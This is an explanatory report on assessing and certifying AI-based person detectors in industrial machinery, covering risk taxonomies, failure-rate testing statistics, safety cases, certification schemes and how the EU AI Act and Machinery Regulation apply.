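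After three rounds of comparison, Steimers and Schneider tested their list on fatal accidents from recent years. If the list was complete, a risk assessment based on it would have to cover every technical fault that investigators found. The list failed this test because it omitted hardware, and weak hardware had contributed to some of the accidents. Steimers and Schneider had not identified hardware from research papers, quality-assurance measures or draft rules.

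They added hardware, partly because AI raises hardware problems of its own. Running a model can take far more calculations and data transfers than running conventional software, which gives a hardware fault more chances to cause a failure. Memory checks are also harder on the graphics processors that often run these models. However, they cite reports that the redundancy inside a model can suppress the effects of some brief memory errors, although engineers cannot reliably predict by how much.

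Accidents are a useful test of a taxonomy because they don't depend on what experts find interesting. But a list may pass only because its categories are very broad. In 2023, after Steimers and Schneider had published their list, a Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Their category "complexity of the task and its environment" covers this accident, since the design did not handle that situation, but it would also cover nearly anything else a designer had failed to anticipate. A developer who read the list in 2022 would not necessarily have asked whether pulling over could do harm.

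A stricter test would be to give the list and the car's design to assessors who had not heard of the accident. If few of them raised the danger of the car moving after a collision, the category would be too broad to help, even though the accident fits it.

### The detector under two schemes

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) states that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Factories therefore have a reason to want detectors like the blade's. The following table classifies five versions of the blade's detector under both TR 5469 and Steimers and Schneider's list.

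| Version | TR 5469 | Steimers and Schneider |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen network that stops the blade | Level A1, class II or III | High automation, complex task, little transparency |
| The same network, used only to sound a warning on a machine with adequate guards | Level C | Lower automation, otherwise much the same |
| The warning version, but it keeps learning in use | Not allowed at level C | The same eight sources, with more concern about control |
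| The blade-stopping version, but it misses wheelchair users more often than others | No change | A problem of fairness |
| The blade-stopping version on hardware suitable for SIL 2 | No change for the network | A better hardware level |

TR 5469 sharply distinguishes products that stop the blade from those that sound a warning, and an assessor needs to know first which of these a product does. Steimers and Schneider's list is better for distinguishing between products that do the same job.

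The two schemes differ most over the learning warning system, which Mattiuzzo and colleagues accepted. Steimers and Schneider would want developers to look closely at how it changes, but their list does not rule it out. TR 5469's table permits learning in use only at level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. (The text is less strict, and says only that such systems need very careful consideration at levels A to C.)

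Whether the warning system belongs at level C or D depends on how operators respond to it. If they come to trust the warning and walk into the danger zone more often, the guards and sensors have to act more often. TR 5469 lists such a change in how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. Mattiuzzo and colleagues left this effect out, so their conclusion could conflict with TR 5469's table.

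The detector that misses wheelchair users shows a weakness in both schemes. Steimers and Schneider include disability among the grounds for unfair treatment, but they place fairness in the ethical block, apart from the sources that directly affect safety. For the blade, a higher miss rate for wheelchair users means more of them are injured, so the fairness problem is also a safety problem. TR 5469 has no heading for fairness. Under it, the fault would count as bias or gaps in the training data, and an assessor might find it only by looking for it specifically.

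A fairness measure would not be enough to fix it. Equality of opportunity, one measure that Steimers and Schneider describe, requires the same true positive rate for each group, which here means catching the same share of each group's entries. If the detector catches 99.9% of people on foot and 99% of wheelchair users, the manufacturer could satisfy the measure by catching fewer people on foot. Setting a maximum miss rate for each group avoids this.

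### Properties, causes and values

The lists also differ because they contain different kinds of thing. The table compares four of them by purpose, method and content.

| Taxonomy | Purpose | Method | Categories | Which of the six properties appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAuA | Prepare changes in the law | Expert interviews and literature | Factors in industrial systems and their environments | Specifiability, predictability, robustness and transparency as examples, and changeability through "mutability" |
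| Steimers and Schneider | Risk assessment | Research, quality-assurance measures, draft rules, fatal accidents | Eight sources of risk | Transparency and controllability as entries, specifiability and changeability within broader ones, robustness as a result |
| TR 5469 | Decide whether existing standards are enough | Literature review and a grid of classes and uses | Six groups of properties and risk factors | Transparency, controllability and specifiability, with changeability and part of robustness within other groups |
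| ISO/IEC 25059 | Describe the quality of AI systems | Extension of a software quality model | Quality characteristics | Robustness, transparency, controllability, and changeability as functional adaptability |

A property describes the product, such as how well a detector works in dust. A cause of failure is something that makes the product worse, such as a gap in the training data. A value is something people want to protect. Steimers and Schneider's list includes all three, for example transparency (a property), weak hardware (a cause of failure) and privacy (a value).

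Suppose the detector misses kneeling fitters because few of its training images show anyone kneeling. An assessor working from a list of properties would measure the miss rate for each posture. Developers working from a list of causes would look for gaps in the data and collect more images. Neither could work out what to do next from a list of values, but values explain why a high miss rate for fitters is unacceptable even if the average miss rate is low.

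*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) connects values to properties explicitly. It starts with goals, one of which is safety, and places security, robustness, reliability and accuracy under that goal. A project team has to establish these properties before it can claim to have reached the goal, but someone still has to decide how robust the system must be.

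Other schemes start with causes. The *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns*, a 2024 method for building safety cases, lists known concerns about AI, and developers using it have to show that each one is absent from their system. This gives developers clear tasks, but the safety case can only be as complete as the list. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, instead derives requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements. Developers then examine the properties and causes that affect a particular requirement, so a list made for one vehicle function may not suit another.

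Mixing kinds of entry is harmless in a checklist but can distort a score. Suppose an assessor deducts a point for each weak entry, and the list includes a changeable environment, low robustness and poor data. If overalls are missing from the training images, the detector could lose three points for that one fault. It might lose only one for a loose camera cable, which could stop it from detecting anyone.

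The manufacturer can avoid this by using causes to decide what to repair and properties to decide whether the repair worked. After adding 3,000 images of kneeling fitters, the developers can cross the gap in the data off their list of causes. But if the detector still misses fitters who kneel behind pallets, they should give the measured miss rate more weight than the completed list.

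## From a property to a certificate

A measured miss rate cannot justify a certificate until someone has decided which misses count, how many are acceptable and how much testing is enough. These decisions turn a property into a requirement, and the requirement into a metric and a threshold. The threshold determines what evidence is needed. An argument then connects that evidence to the machine's safety, and an assessor accepts or rejects the argument.

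### A threshold for dust on the lens

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the detector is robust to dust. If the lens is usually clean, the limit for entries when it is dusty can be looser than the limit of one miss in ten million for all entries together. The blade stop as a whole may fail dangerously once per million hours, and the manufacturer might reserve a fifth of that allowance, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, for misses when the lens is dusty. If people enter ten times an hour and the lens is dusty for 2% of entries, there are 0.2 such entries an hour, and the detector may miss one in a million of them.

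An air jet that cleans the lens can relax the threshold further. If the jet reduces dusty entries to 0.02% of all entries, the same allowance permits one miss in 10,000 dusty entries.

| Link | Dust on the lens |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness |
| Requirement | Stop the blade for anyone who enters while dust covers up to 5% of the lens |
| Metric | Share of dusty entries in which the detector misses the person in every image before the deadline |
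| Threshold | One in 10,000 |
| Evidence | 30,000 recorded dusty entries without a miss, and tests of the air jet |
| Argument | Dusty entries are rare, and the detector catches nearly everyone during them |
| Decision | Certify the detector for machines with the air jet, ask for more evidence, or refuse |

TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, divides the making of an AI system into three stages. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, list the topics that affect them, find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. For dust, the criteria might be:

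1. Data acquisition: a sensor in the camera housing stops the machine whenever dust covers more than 5% of the lens.
2. Learning from data and human knowledge: the training set has at least 500 images through a dusty lens for each posture, and two people label every image.
3. Processing and output: the detector misses nobody in 30,000 recorded dusty entries.

A detector that meets the second criterion is more likely to meet the third, but the second cannot replace the third, because a network can train on 500 dusty images of kneeling fitters and still fail to detect kneeling fitters.

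TR 5469 works through a similar product, a warehouse robot whose cameras and neural network trigger a protective stop. Its example assigns robustness only to the first and third stages. This is strange, because an annex of the same document lists adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs, as a way to make a model robust. To assess the robot's network, TR 5469 suggests metrics for pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets. The cameras would record an entry into the blade's danger zone as a sequence of images, so the sequence metric is most closely related to injuries.

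The criteria also have to fit a general standard of acceptable risk that does not depend on the technology. One such standard is ALARP, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so meeting the threshold may not be enough. If a second air jet cost €50 and halved the number of dusty entries, the manufacturer would need a good reason not to fit it.

### Three million hours without a failure

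The figure of 30,000 entries comes from a rule for failure rates. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn is about 3, so n hours without a failure rule out any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most one failure per million hours therefore takes three million hours without a failure. The same rule applies to entries, so showing that the system misses at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 entries without a miss.

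Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, states that this bound requires independent trials and a fixed acceptance rule. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If its manufacturer ran the test fourteen times and reported only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be 51%. TR 5469's robot example accordingly includes stopping criteria that the testers set in advance.

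A detector that fails less often than permitted can still fail the test. At half the permitted failure rate, it has only a 22% chance of running for three million hours without a failure, and at a tenth of the permitted rate it has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the test has to run for about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

Software engineers ran into this limit long before neural networks became common. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, because it would take too long. That same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave another version of the argument. Suppose someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for t hours without failing. The probability density for the rate λ is then te^(−λt). The chance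 of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), which averages to one half over this density, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only a 50% chance of doing so for a second year.

### From missed images to missed people

Measuring a failure rate per image takes much less time than measuring one per hour. At 20 images a second, a camera takes a million images in about 14 hours, which is more than enough to show that a detector misses people in 1% of images. Converting that rate into a number of missed people is difficult.

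Suppose the controller checks ten images of each entry and fails to stop the blade only if the detector misses the person in all ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At ten entries an hour, the blade would fail to stop for someone about once every 10¹⁵ years. If a miss in one image means a miss in all ten, the probability is 1%, and the blade would fail to stop for someone about once every ten hours.

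Most cases lie between these extremes. The table assumes that the detector misses 1% of images overall and shows how the result depends on the chance that one miss follows another.

| Chance that the next image is also a miss | People missed in all ten images |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 28% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 160 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Testers would probably be too optimistic if they measured how often one miss follows another and read the result from the table, because the table assumes that the chance of another miss stays the same throughout an entry. After nine misses in a row, the person is probably hard to detect, for example because they are kneeling behind a pallet, and a tenth miss is almost certain. If the detector misses the person in every image of one entry in a thousand, it misses at least one person in a thousand,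 however independent its errors are in other scenes. Testers therefore have to count complete entries, and they need 30 million of them to support a limit of one in ten million.

### Prior evidence, redundancy and field data

Engineers have three main replies to this problem. The first is that they know something about a product before they test it. They might, for example, have inspected the training data and proved some properties of the network. Suppose this leaves them 90% sure that the detector fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to 10⁻⁵. After 300,000 hours without a failure, a tenth of the usual requirement, the probability of the hidden fault falls to 0.6%. But if the fault would raise the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still twice the limit, its probability falls only to about 6%. How much prior knowledge can shorten testing therefore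 depends on which faults the engineers considered, and nobody can measure the initial 90% directly.

Redundancy is another reply. If the camera and a heat sensor fail independently, testers can check the camera's limit of one miss in a thousand with 3,000 entries and the heat sensor's limit of one in ten thousand with 30,000. But Butler and Finelli objected that tests cannot establish the independence either. Showing directly that the two sensors fail together less than once in ten million entries takes 30 million entries, the same as for a single detector.

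Failures are often not independent in practice. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Tan cites a similar result for more than 350 language models, in which the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A camera and a heat sensor at least work on different physical principles. Tan also cites Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to protect a weakly assured component with a strongly assured guard or a different kind of backup, much as a Simplex architecture does.

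The third reply is to collect the hours in use. A thousand machines running around the clock reach three million hours in 125 days. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer could start with a few supervised products and sell more, with less supervision, as the evidence grows. The blade's manufacturer could first install the detector behind a conventional guard that stops the machine for any object, and count how often the guard stops it for a person the detector missed. The main weakness is that a workshop with such a guard has to keep pallets out of the zone, so the collected hours would not include the many difficult scenes that pallets cause.

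Someone also has to notice the missed detections. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) suggests an indicator that counts misses in successive images and raises an alarm after, for example, five. The blade's original controller checks only five images, so by the fifth miss it has already failed to stop the blade. An alarm after two or three would warn the manufacturer while people are still safe. The indicator needs a way to recognise a miss, such as a second sensor, or software that detects when someone disappears from the third image and reappears in the fifth.

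### Safety cases

Certifiers of conventional software can go through a list of recommended techniques. The certifier exida (2025) states that two of them, tracing requirements to the implementation and code coverage analysis, do not directly apply to typical AI models. Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. A neural network runs largely the same code for every image, so one picture of an empty floor could give almost complete coverage.

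Many safety researchers recommend a safety case instead. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For dust on the lens, part of the safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: dust on the lens does not make the blade unacceptably dangerous.
- Sub-claim: the machine cannot run with dust on more than 5% of the lens. The evidence is a series of tests of the dirt sensor.
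- Sub-claim: at most 0.02% of entries happen through a dusty lens. The evidence is a year of records from workshops with the air jet.
- Sub-claim: the detector misses at most one person in 10,000 of those entries. The evidence is the 30,000 recorded entries.
- Assumption: the dust in the tests affects images in the same way as the dust in workshops.

If the sub-claims and the assumption hold, the main claim should follow, and an assessor can examine each part separately. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. One defeater here is that the tests used dry dust, while sawdust in a real workshop mixes with oil and smears.

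*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorts such defeaters into seven categories. In one example of faulty logic, the developers of a small drone conclude from two one-minute flights that its battery will last eight minutes. Another example is the circular argument that the battery won't fail if it works correctly. A metric can also be inadequate, as a miss rate per image is for the blade. The researchers found only six suitable safety arguments in ten papers, including their own, so the list may well be incomplete. They also report that investigators have linked several aviation incidents in part to flawed safety cases.

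An assessor also needs a rule for incomplete evidence. Suppose the manufacturer has recorded only 12,000 dusty entries, with no misses. They support a limit of one miss in 4,000, so the assessor should ask for more tests or for proof that dusty entries are rarer than 0.02%. Tan applied a rule of this kind when analysing the structure of an aircraft wing part. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence for their precision fell short of a standard set in advance, so Tan referred the result to an engineer's judgement instead of counting it as a pass.

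### AMLAS and the word "sufficient"

AMLAS, the method that the developers of the SMIRK pedestrian detector followed, builds a safety case for a machine learning component in six stages. Developers set the scope, derive safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces part of the argument, and AMLAS provides a template for that part.

AMLAS divides a claim about sufficient safety, over many steps, into claims such as "the training data are of sufficient quality" and "the trained model is sufficiently correct". Wolny and colleagues report an objection from Kläs and colleagues that what counts as sufficient in one claim depends on the others. For example, 500 dusty images of each posture may be enough for one network and too few for another. An assessor therefore cannot approve the data before seeing how well the model performs, which defeats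 the purpose of dividing the claim.

The objection is sound, but manufacturers can avoid much of the problem by replacing "sufficient" with numbers. The claim that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000 dusty entries is true or false whatever the quality of the training data. Data quality is then a reason to expect the detector to meet that limit, and it helps engineers find the cause if the detector fails. Locherer and colleagues also want precise claims that turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model, though they call this a great challenge.

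Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases make products safer. Wolny and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the same is true of many software engineering methods because experiments are laborious and expensive. Serious accidents are also rare, so comparing products with and without safety cases would take many products and many years. The main argument for using safety cases is that they make assumptions visible, such as the one about dry dust.

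Safety cases are common in the car industry but unusual among machine builders, and Wolny and colleagues found no detailed example for AI in machinery. They propose that researchers and companies develop one in public and collect objections to it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that focuses on road vehicles, helps assessors check whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, but a complete case can still contain a weak argument. Wolny and colleagues warn that following such guidance can hardly guarantee acceptance by notified bodies, the organisations that EU states designate to assess conformity. Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic approach for AI.

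### What existing schemes certify

Certificates that mention AI can cover very different things.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 certificate | How a company manages the development of AI for vehicles | First TÜV Rheinland certificate in August 2026 |
| TÜV Austria audit catalogue | One AI system in a defined domain | In use |
| EASA learning assurance | How developers train and verify a model for aviation | Guidance |
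| ED-324/ARP6983 | How developers build machine learning components for aviation | Draft |
| IEC 61508 certificate | A safety function at a stated integrity level | At least one AI camera sensor, at SIL 1 |

The first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate from TÜV Rheinland (2026) covers the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, not any vehicle or model. Good processes make failures less likely, but a company can follow them and still build an inadequate detector. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) describe a student prototype that controls access to a dangerous area. They followed principles from ISO/PAS 8800 and two machinery standards, and their best version reached 97% accuracy with a small group of people in one fixed setting. They conclude that safety systems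 will need better data and wider testing.

The TÜV Austria audit catalogue examines the AI system itself, and its auditors have used it on several systems already in operation. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, its three parts cover secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part, with its risk-based performance levels and statistical tests, comes closest to the chain for dust. The auditors have found faults including data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training. If images of the same fitter on the same afternoon appeared in both sets, the test results would overstate the detector's performance on strangers. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises independent certification through TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture. According to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung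 in den Regelbetrieb*, the TÜV organisations have also tested a shared programme with three partners, including the police of Baden-Württemberg, and plan regular operation from 2027.

The value of a catalogue of checks depends on its thresholds. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues) proposes a catalogue that connects five properties to 21 checks on data collection, training and evaluation. In the paper's example, an AI system that outlines tumours in medical scans passes the check on data diversity if its images come from at least three scanner manufacturers and include three types of scan. An auditor can easily verify this, but the example doesn't show that three manufacturers are enough to keep the number of missed tumours acceptably low.

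Aviation has the most detailed plans for assessing how developers train a model. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper, before its guidance of June 2026. In the usual V-shaped process, engineers break requirements down to individual components, then test from the components up to the whole system. EASA's W-shaped process adds steps for training the model and verifying what it has learned. As Christensen and colleagues describe them, the objectives require developers to put numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, verify it against formal requirements, and show that it is stable throughout its operational design domain. According to the concept paper, statistical tests are not sufficient on their own, because no finite test set can cover a very large range of inputs.

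Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some machine learning systems, including one that recognises runway signs, can meet conventional aviation rules up to level C, the middle of five levels based on how serious a failure would be. Conventional verification is not enough for higher levels. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American standard, is meant to define a development process for machine learning components in aviation. Tan described it as still a draft in October 2026.

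At least one company has a certificate for a function like the blade stop. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a critical zone and can stop the machine. Invanta calls the sensor the first of its kind in the world to receive such a certificate. This suggests that AI can now be used in safety-critical environments at the lowest integrity level, although Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable person detection* states that technical and legislative challenges prevent its use in such environments.

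At ten entries an hour, SIL 1 would allow one miss in a million entries. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure. Invanta's announcement does not name the certifier, give a miss rate or explain how the assessors treated people the network fails to recognise.

Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers a conventional ultrasonic sensor that detects people and objects in a protective zone. It rates the sensor suitable for SIL 2, with separate entries for random hardware failures and systematic capability. Systematic capability reflects how well the developers guarded against design mistakes. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* gives the probability of a dangerous failure as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 20 million failure-free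 hours, so it almost certainly comes from the known failure rates of the components.

Under IEC 61508, an AI camera's failure to detect a fitter would count as a systematic fault. For such faults, assessors grade the developers' methods instead of calculating a failure rate. The camera could therefore have a SIL certificate that sets no numerical limit on how many people it misses, so a buyer should also ask for its measured miss rate.

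## How laws use these properties

Even with a SIL certificate, the manufacturer must meet the EU's legal requirements for machinery before selling the blade machine there. Some of these requirements depend on properties of the AI inside the machine. Laws use such properties to define which products they cover, how strictly a product must be assessed, and what requirements it must meet.

| Legal use | Example | Result for the frozen detector |
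|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The EU's AI Act defines AI partly by its autonomy | The definition covers it |
| Strictness of assessment | EU machinery law requires a notified body for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" | Disputed |
| Requirement | EU machinery law requires control systems to withstand outside influences | It has to cope with dust and glare |

Wording that works for one of these uses may be too loose for another. A requirement to withstand outside influences such as dust can leave the permitted amount to a standard. But wording that determines whether a notified body must take part has to be clear to the manufacturer before the assessment starts.

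### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Because adaptation is optional, the definition includes the frozen detector. Inference separates AI from software whose rules people wrote in full, so the definition excludes the conventional system with three optical sensors. It covers the decision tree in the die-casting plant if the tree learned its rules from data, even though assessors can check it with recognised methods.

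Most of the Act's technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Three of its articles correspond to properties of AI:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires that the organisations using a system can interpret its output. The instructions must state its accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks.
- Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, and bring the system to a safe stop.
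- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning, it also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Specifiability, predictability and changeability have no article of their own, but other provisions cover parts of them. For example, the provider has to state an intended purpose, and a substantial modification leads to a new assessment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists unpredictable model behaviour among the risks that the Act's requirements address. But no article requires a provider to show how well anyone can forecast a system's failures. If a detector tended to miss kneeling fitters, the instructions would have to mention this only if the provider knew about it or could have foreseen it.

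Article 14 is narrower than controllability because it covers only intervention by people, not by other devices. People are too slow to overrule the blade's detector, so human oversight alone would not protect someone the detector missed.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Wolny and colleagues point out that it avoids the term "artificial intelligence". It refers instead to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and how strictly some products are assessed depends on whether they fit this description.

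| Group | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, and safety functions with self-evolving behaviour | A notified body always takes part |
| Annex I, Part B | Some hand-loaded circular saws, and protective devices that detect people | The manufacturer alone, if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body takes part |
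| Products not listed | Most other machinery | The manufacturer alone |

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Wolny and colleagues take it to cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude the blade's frozen detector. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads it more broadly, writing that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume.

The Regulation's wording supports the narrow reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that they can foresee, at the time of sale, arising from an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network does not evolve after sale, so its manufacturer would have no such hazards to consider.

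The purpose of Part A supports the broader reading. A category with a serious potential risk belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Both conditions could apply to a frozen neural network as well as to one that keeps learning. The European Commission could settle the question for person detectors by moving them from Part B to Part A, which the Regulation allows it to do without a new law.

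### What machinery law requires of the detector

The Machinery Regulation sets requirements related to all six properties, though it doesn't use their names.

| Property | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | No separate article | The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment |
| Predictability | No separate article | Where relevant, self-evolving machines must tell operators what they are going to do and why |
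| Robustness | Article 15 | Control systems must withstand outside influences, including foreseeable attacks |
| Transparency | Article 13 | The machine must log which versions of its safety software are installed after sale |
| Controllability | Article 14 | Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping |
| Changeability | No separate article, but Article 15 covers feedback loops | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation |

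The rule on changes means the manufacturer has to lock the blade's detection threshold, because a supervisor who raised it could leave a fitter unprotected. A detector that learned from a "nobody there" button would also break the rule if the corrections made it miss more people. Part A therefore limits how learning safety functions may behave even after a notified body has approved them. The manufacturer still has to show that nothing they learn can create a hazardous situation.

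Other requirements fit a neural network less well. Authorities can ask for a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as human-readable software written in a programming language. The detector's program meets this definition, but the parameters that determine whether it recognises a kneeling fitter do not. An authority could therefore receive all the source code and learn almost nothing about which people the detector misses.

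For self-evolving systems, the manufacturer must also enable the machine to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. The Regulation does not specify which data. Uncompressed images from the blade's camera would fill about 95 terabytes in a year. The scores alone would need less than three gigabytes, but nobody could tell from them whom the detector had missed. On the narrow reading, a machine with a frozen detector would not have to record the images or the scores.

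Machinery law also limits reliance on human attention more than the AI Act does. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and supervising the blade's detector is this kind of monitoring.

### A risk class that depends on a standard

Suppose a supplier sells the detector separately to makers of blade machines. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is then a safety component. If it keeps learning, it belongs in Part A. If its network is frozen and the narrow reading is right, it belongs in Part B, as a protective device that detects people.

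Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system in a product high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require third-party conformity assessment. The detector clearly meets the first condition. The European Commission gives, as an example of a safety component, a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop to prevent injury.

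Whether the detector meets the other condition depends on Part B. If no harmonised standard exists for this kind of detector, a notified body has to take part and the detector is high-risk. If one exists and the supplier follows it, no notified body is needed and the same detector, with the same network and miss rate, falls into a lower class with fewer duties. In 2025, Wolny and colleagues found that the detector's risk class might therefore depend on the progress of standardisation.

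This rule makes some sense because a good standard is itself a safeguard, requiring suppliers that follow it to pass tests that experts chose for that kind of product. But under the rule, the supplier can't know the detector's risk class years in advance, when it decides how to collect training data and what to document.

The rules differ again if the blade machine's manufacturer builds the detector itself. Part A has a separate entry for self-evolving systems built into a machine, but Part B has none for built-in person detectors. A frozen detector would apparently be assessed by the same route as the machine it is built into. If that machine is on neither list, the manufacturer alone assesses it, and the detector would not be high-risk.

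### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made this analysis partly out of date. The AI Act's Annex I divides product laws into two sections. Articles 13 to 15 apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as lifts. For products under Section B, the requirements apply through the law for that type of product. The regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Articles 13 to 15 will not apply directly to the blade's detector, even if it is high-risk. Instead, the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

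Article 6(1) still applies to machinery, and the new requirements will cover only the AI it classifies as high-risk. So the answer to the question Wolny and colleagues raised still matters, but it now determines which requirements of machinery law apply to the detector.

The amending regulation also casts some doubt on their answer. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that manufacturers can keep using a procedure based on harmonised standards for products that contain high-risk AI. If following such a standard took the AI out of the high-risk class, this statement would apply to almost no products. It therefore suggests that the class depends on the product category, regardless of which procedure the manufacturer chooses. However, the recital refers to Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

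Guidance has not clearly resolved this either. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines require the sector's lawmakers to have concluded that a product's risk calls for a notified body. For person detectors, lawmakers concluded this only for products that don't follow suitable standards.

Each reading could also lead to a result that supports it. Suppose a standard for person detectors covers all of today's machinery requirements but not the AI requirements that the Commission will add. If a detector that follows the standard is not high-risk, the new requirements do not apply to it, so the standard covers everything relevant and the supplier needs no notified body. If the detector is high-risk, the new requirements apply, so the standard does not cover everything and the supplier needs a notified body. The Commission could prevent this circularity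 by stating in its new rules whether Part B person detectors count as high-risk.

The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The model that counts finished panels is therefore not a safety component, but the system that only sounds a warning when someone enters the danger zone probably still is, because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

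### Simplification or a gap?

The European Parliament's press release on its June 2026 vote for the amendment, *AI Act* (2026), listed "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the results. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, called the move to Section B one of the most alarming parts of the agreement and said it was not a technical adjustment. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article in Social Europe, attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment as more cosmetic than real because it leaves in place what Raposo considers excessive demands on high-risk AI.

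So far, the move itself has not delayed AI requirements for machinery beyond those for other products. The same amendment postponed the duties for AI in products under Section A from August 2027 to August 2028, which is also the deadline for the new machinery requirements. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The unions' concern would be justified if the Commission missed the deadline or wrote weaker rules, since lifts would then have AI requirements that machines lacked.

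| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products under Section A, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to the blade's detector for more than 18 months without the additional AI requirements. The general rules on control systems will still apply throughout that period.

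Changeability also affects these dates. If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the AI Act's duties begin, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lift manufacturer could sell one lift with an AI door controller in July 2028 and keep selling that design. This spares manufacturers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve their designs.

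### Standards that arrive late

Both laws leave the details to harmonised standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but a product that conforms to them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

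That standard covers how a company works and sets no limit on how many people a detector may miss, so a standard on accuracy or robustness would help the blade's manufacturer more. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new machinery requirements, but this helps little while most of those standards are missing.

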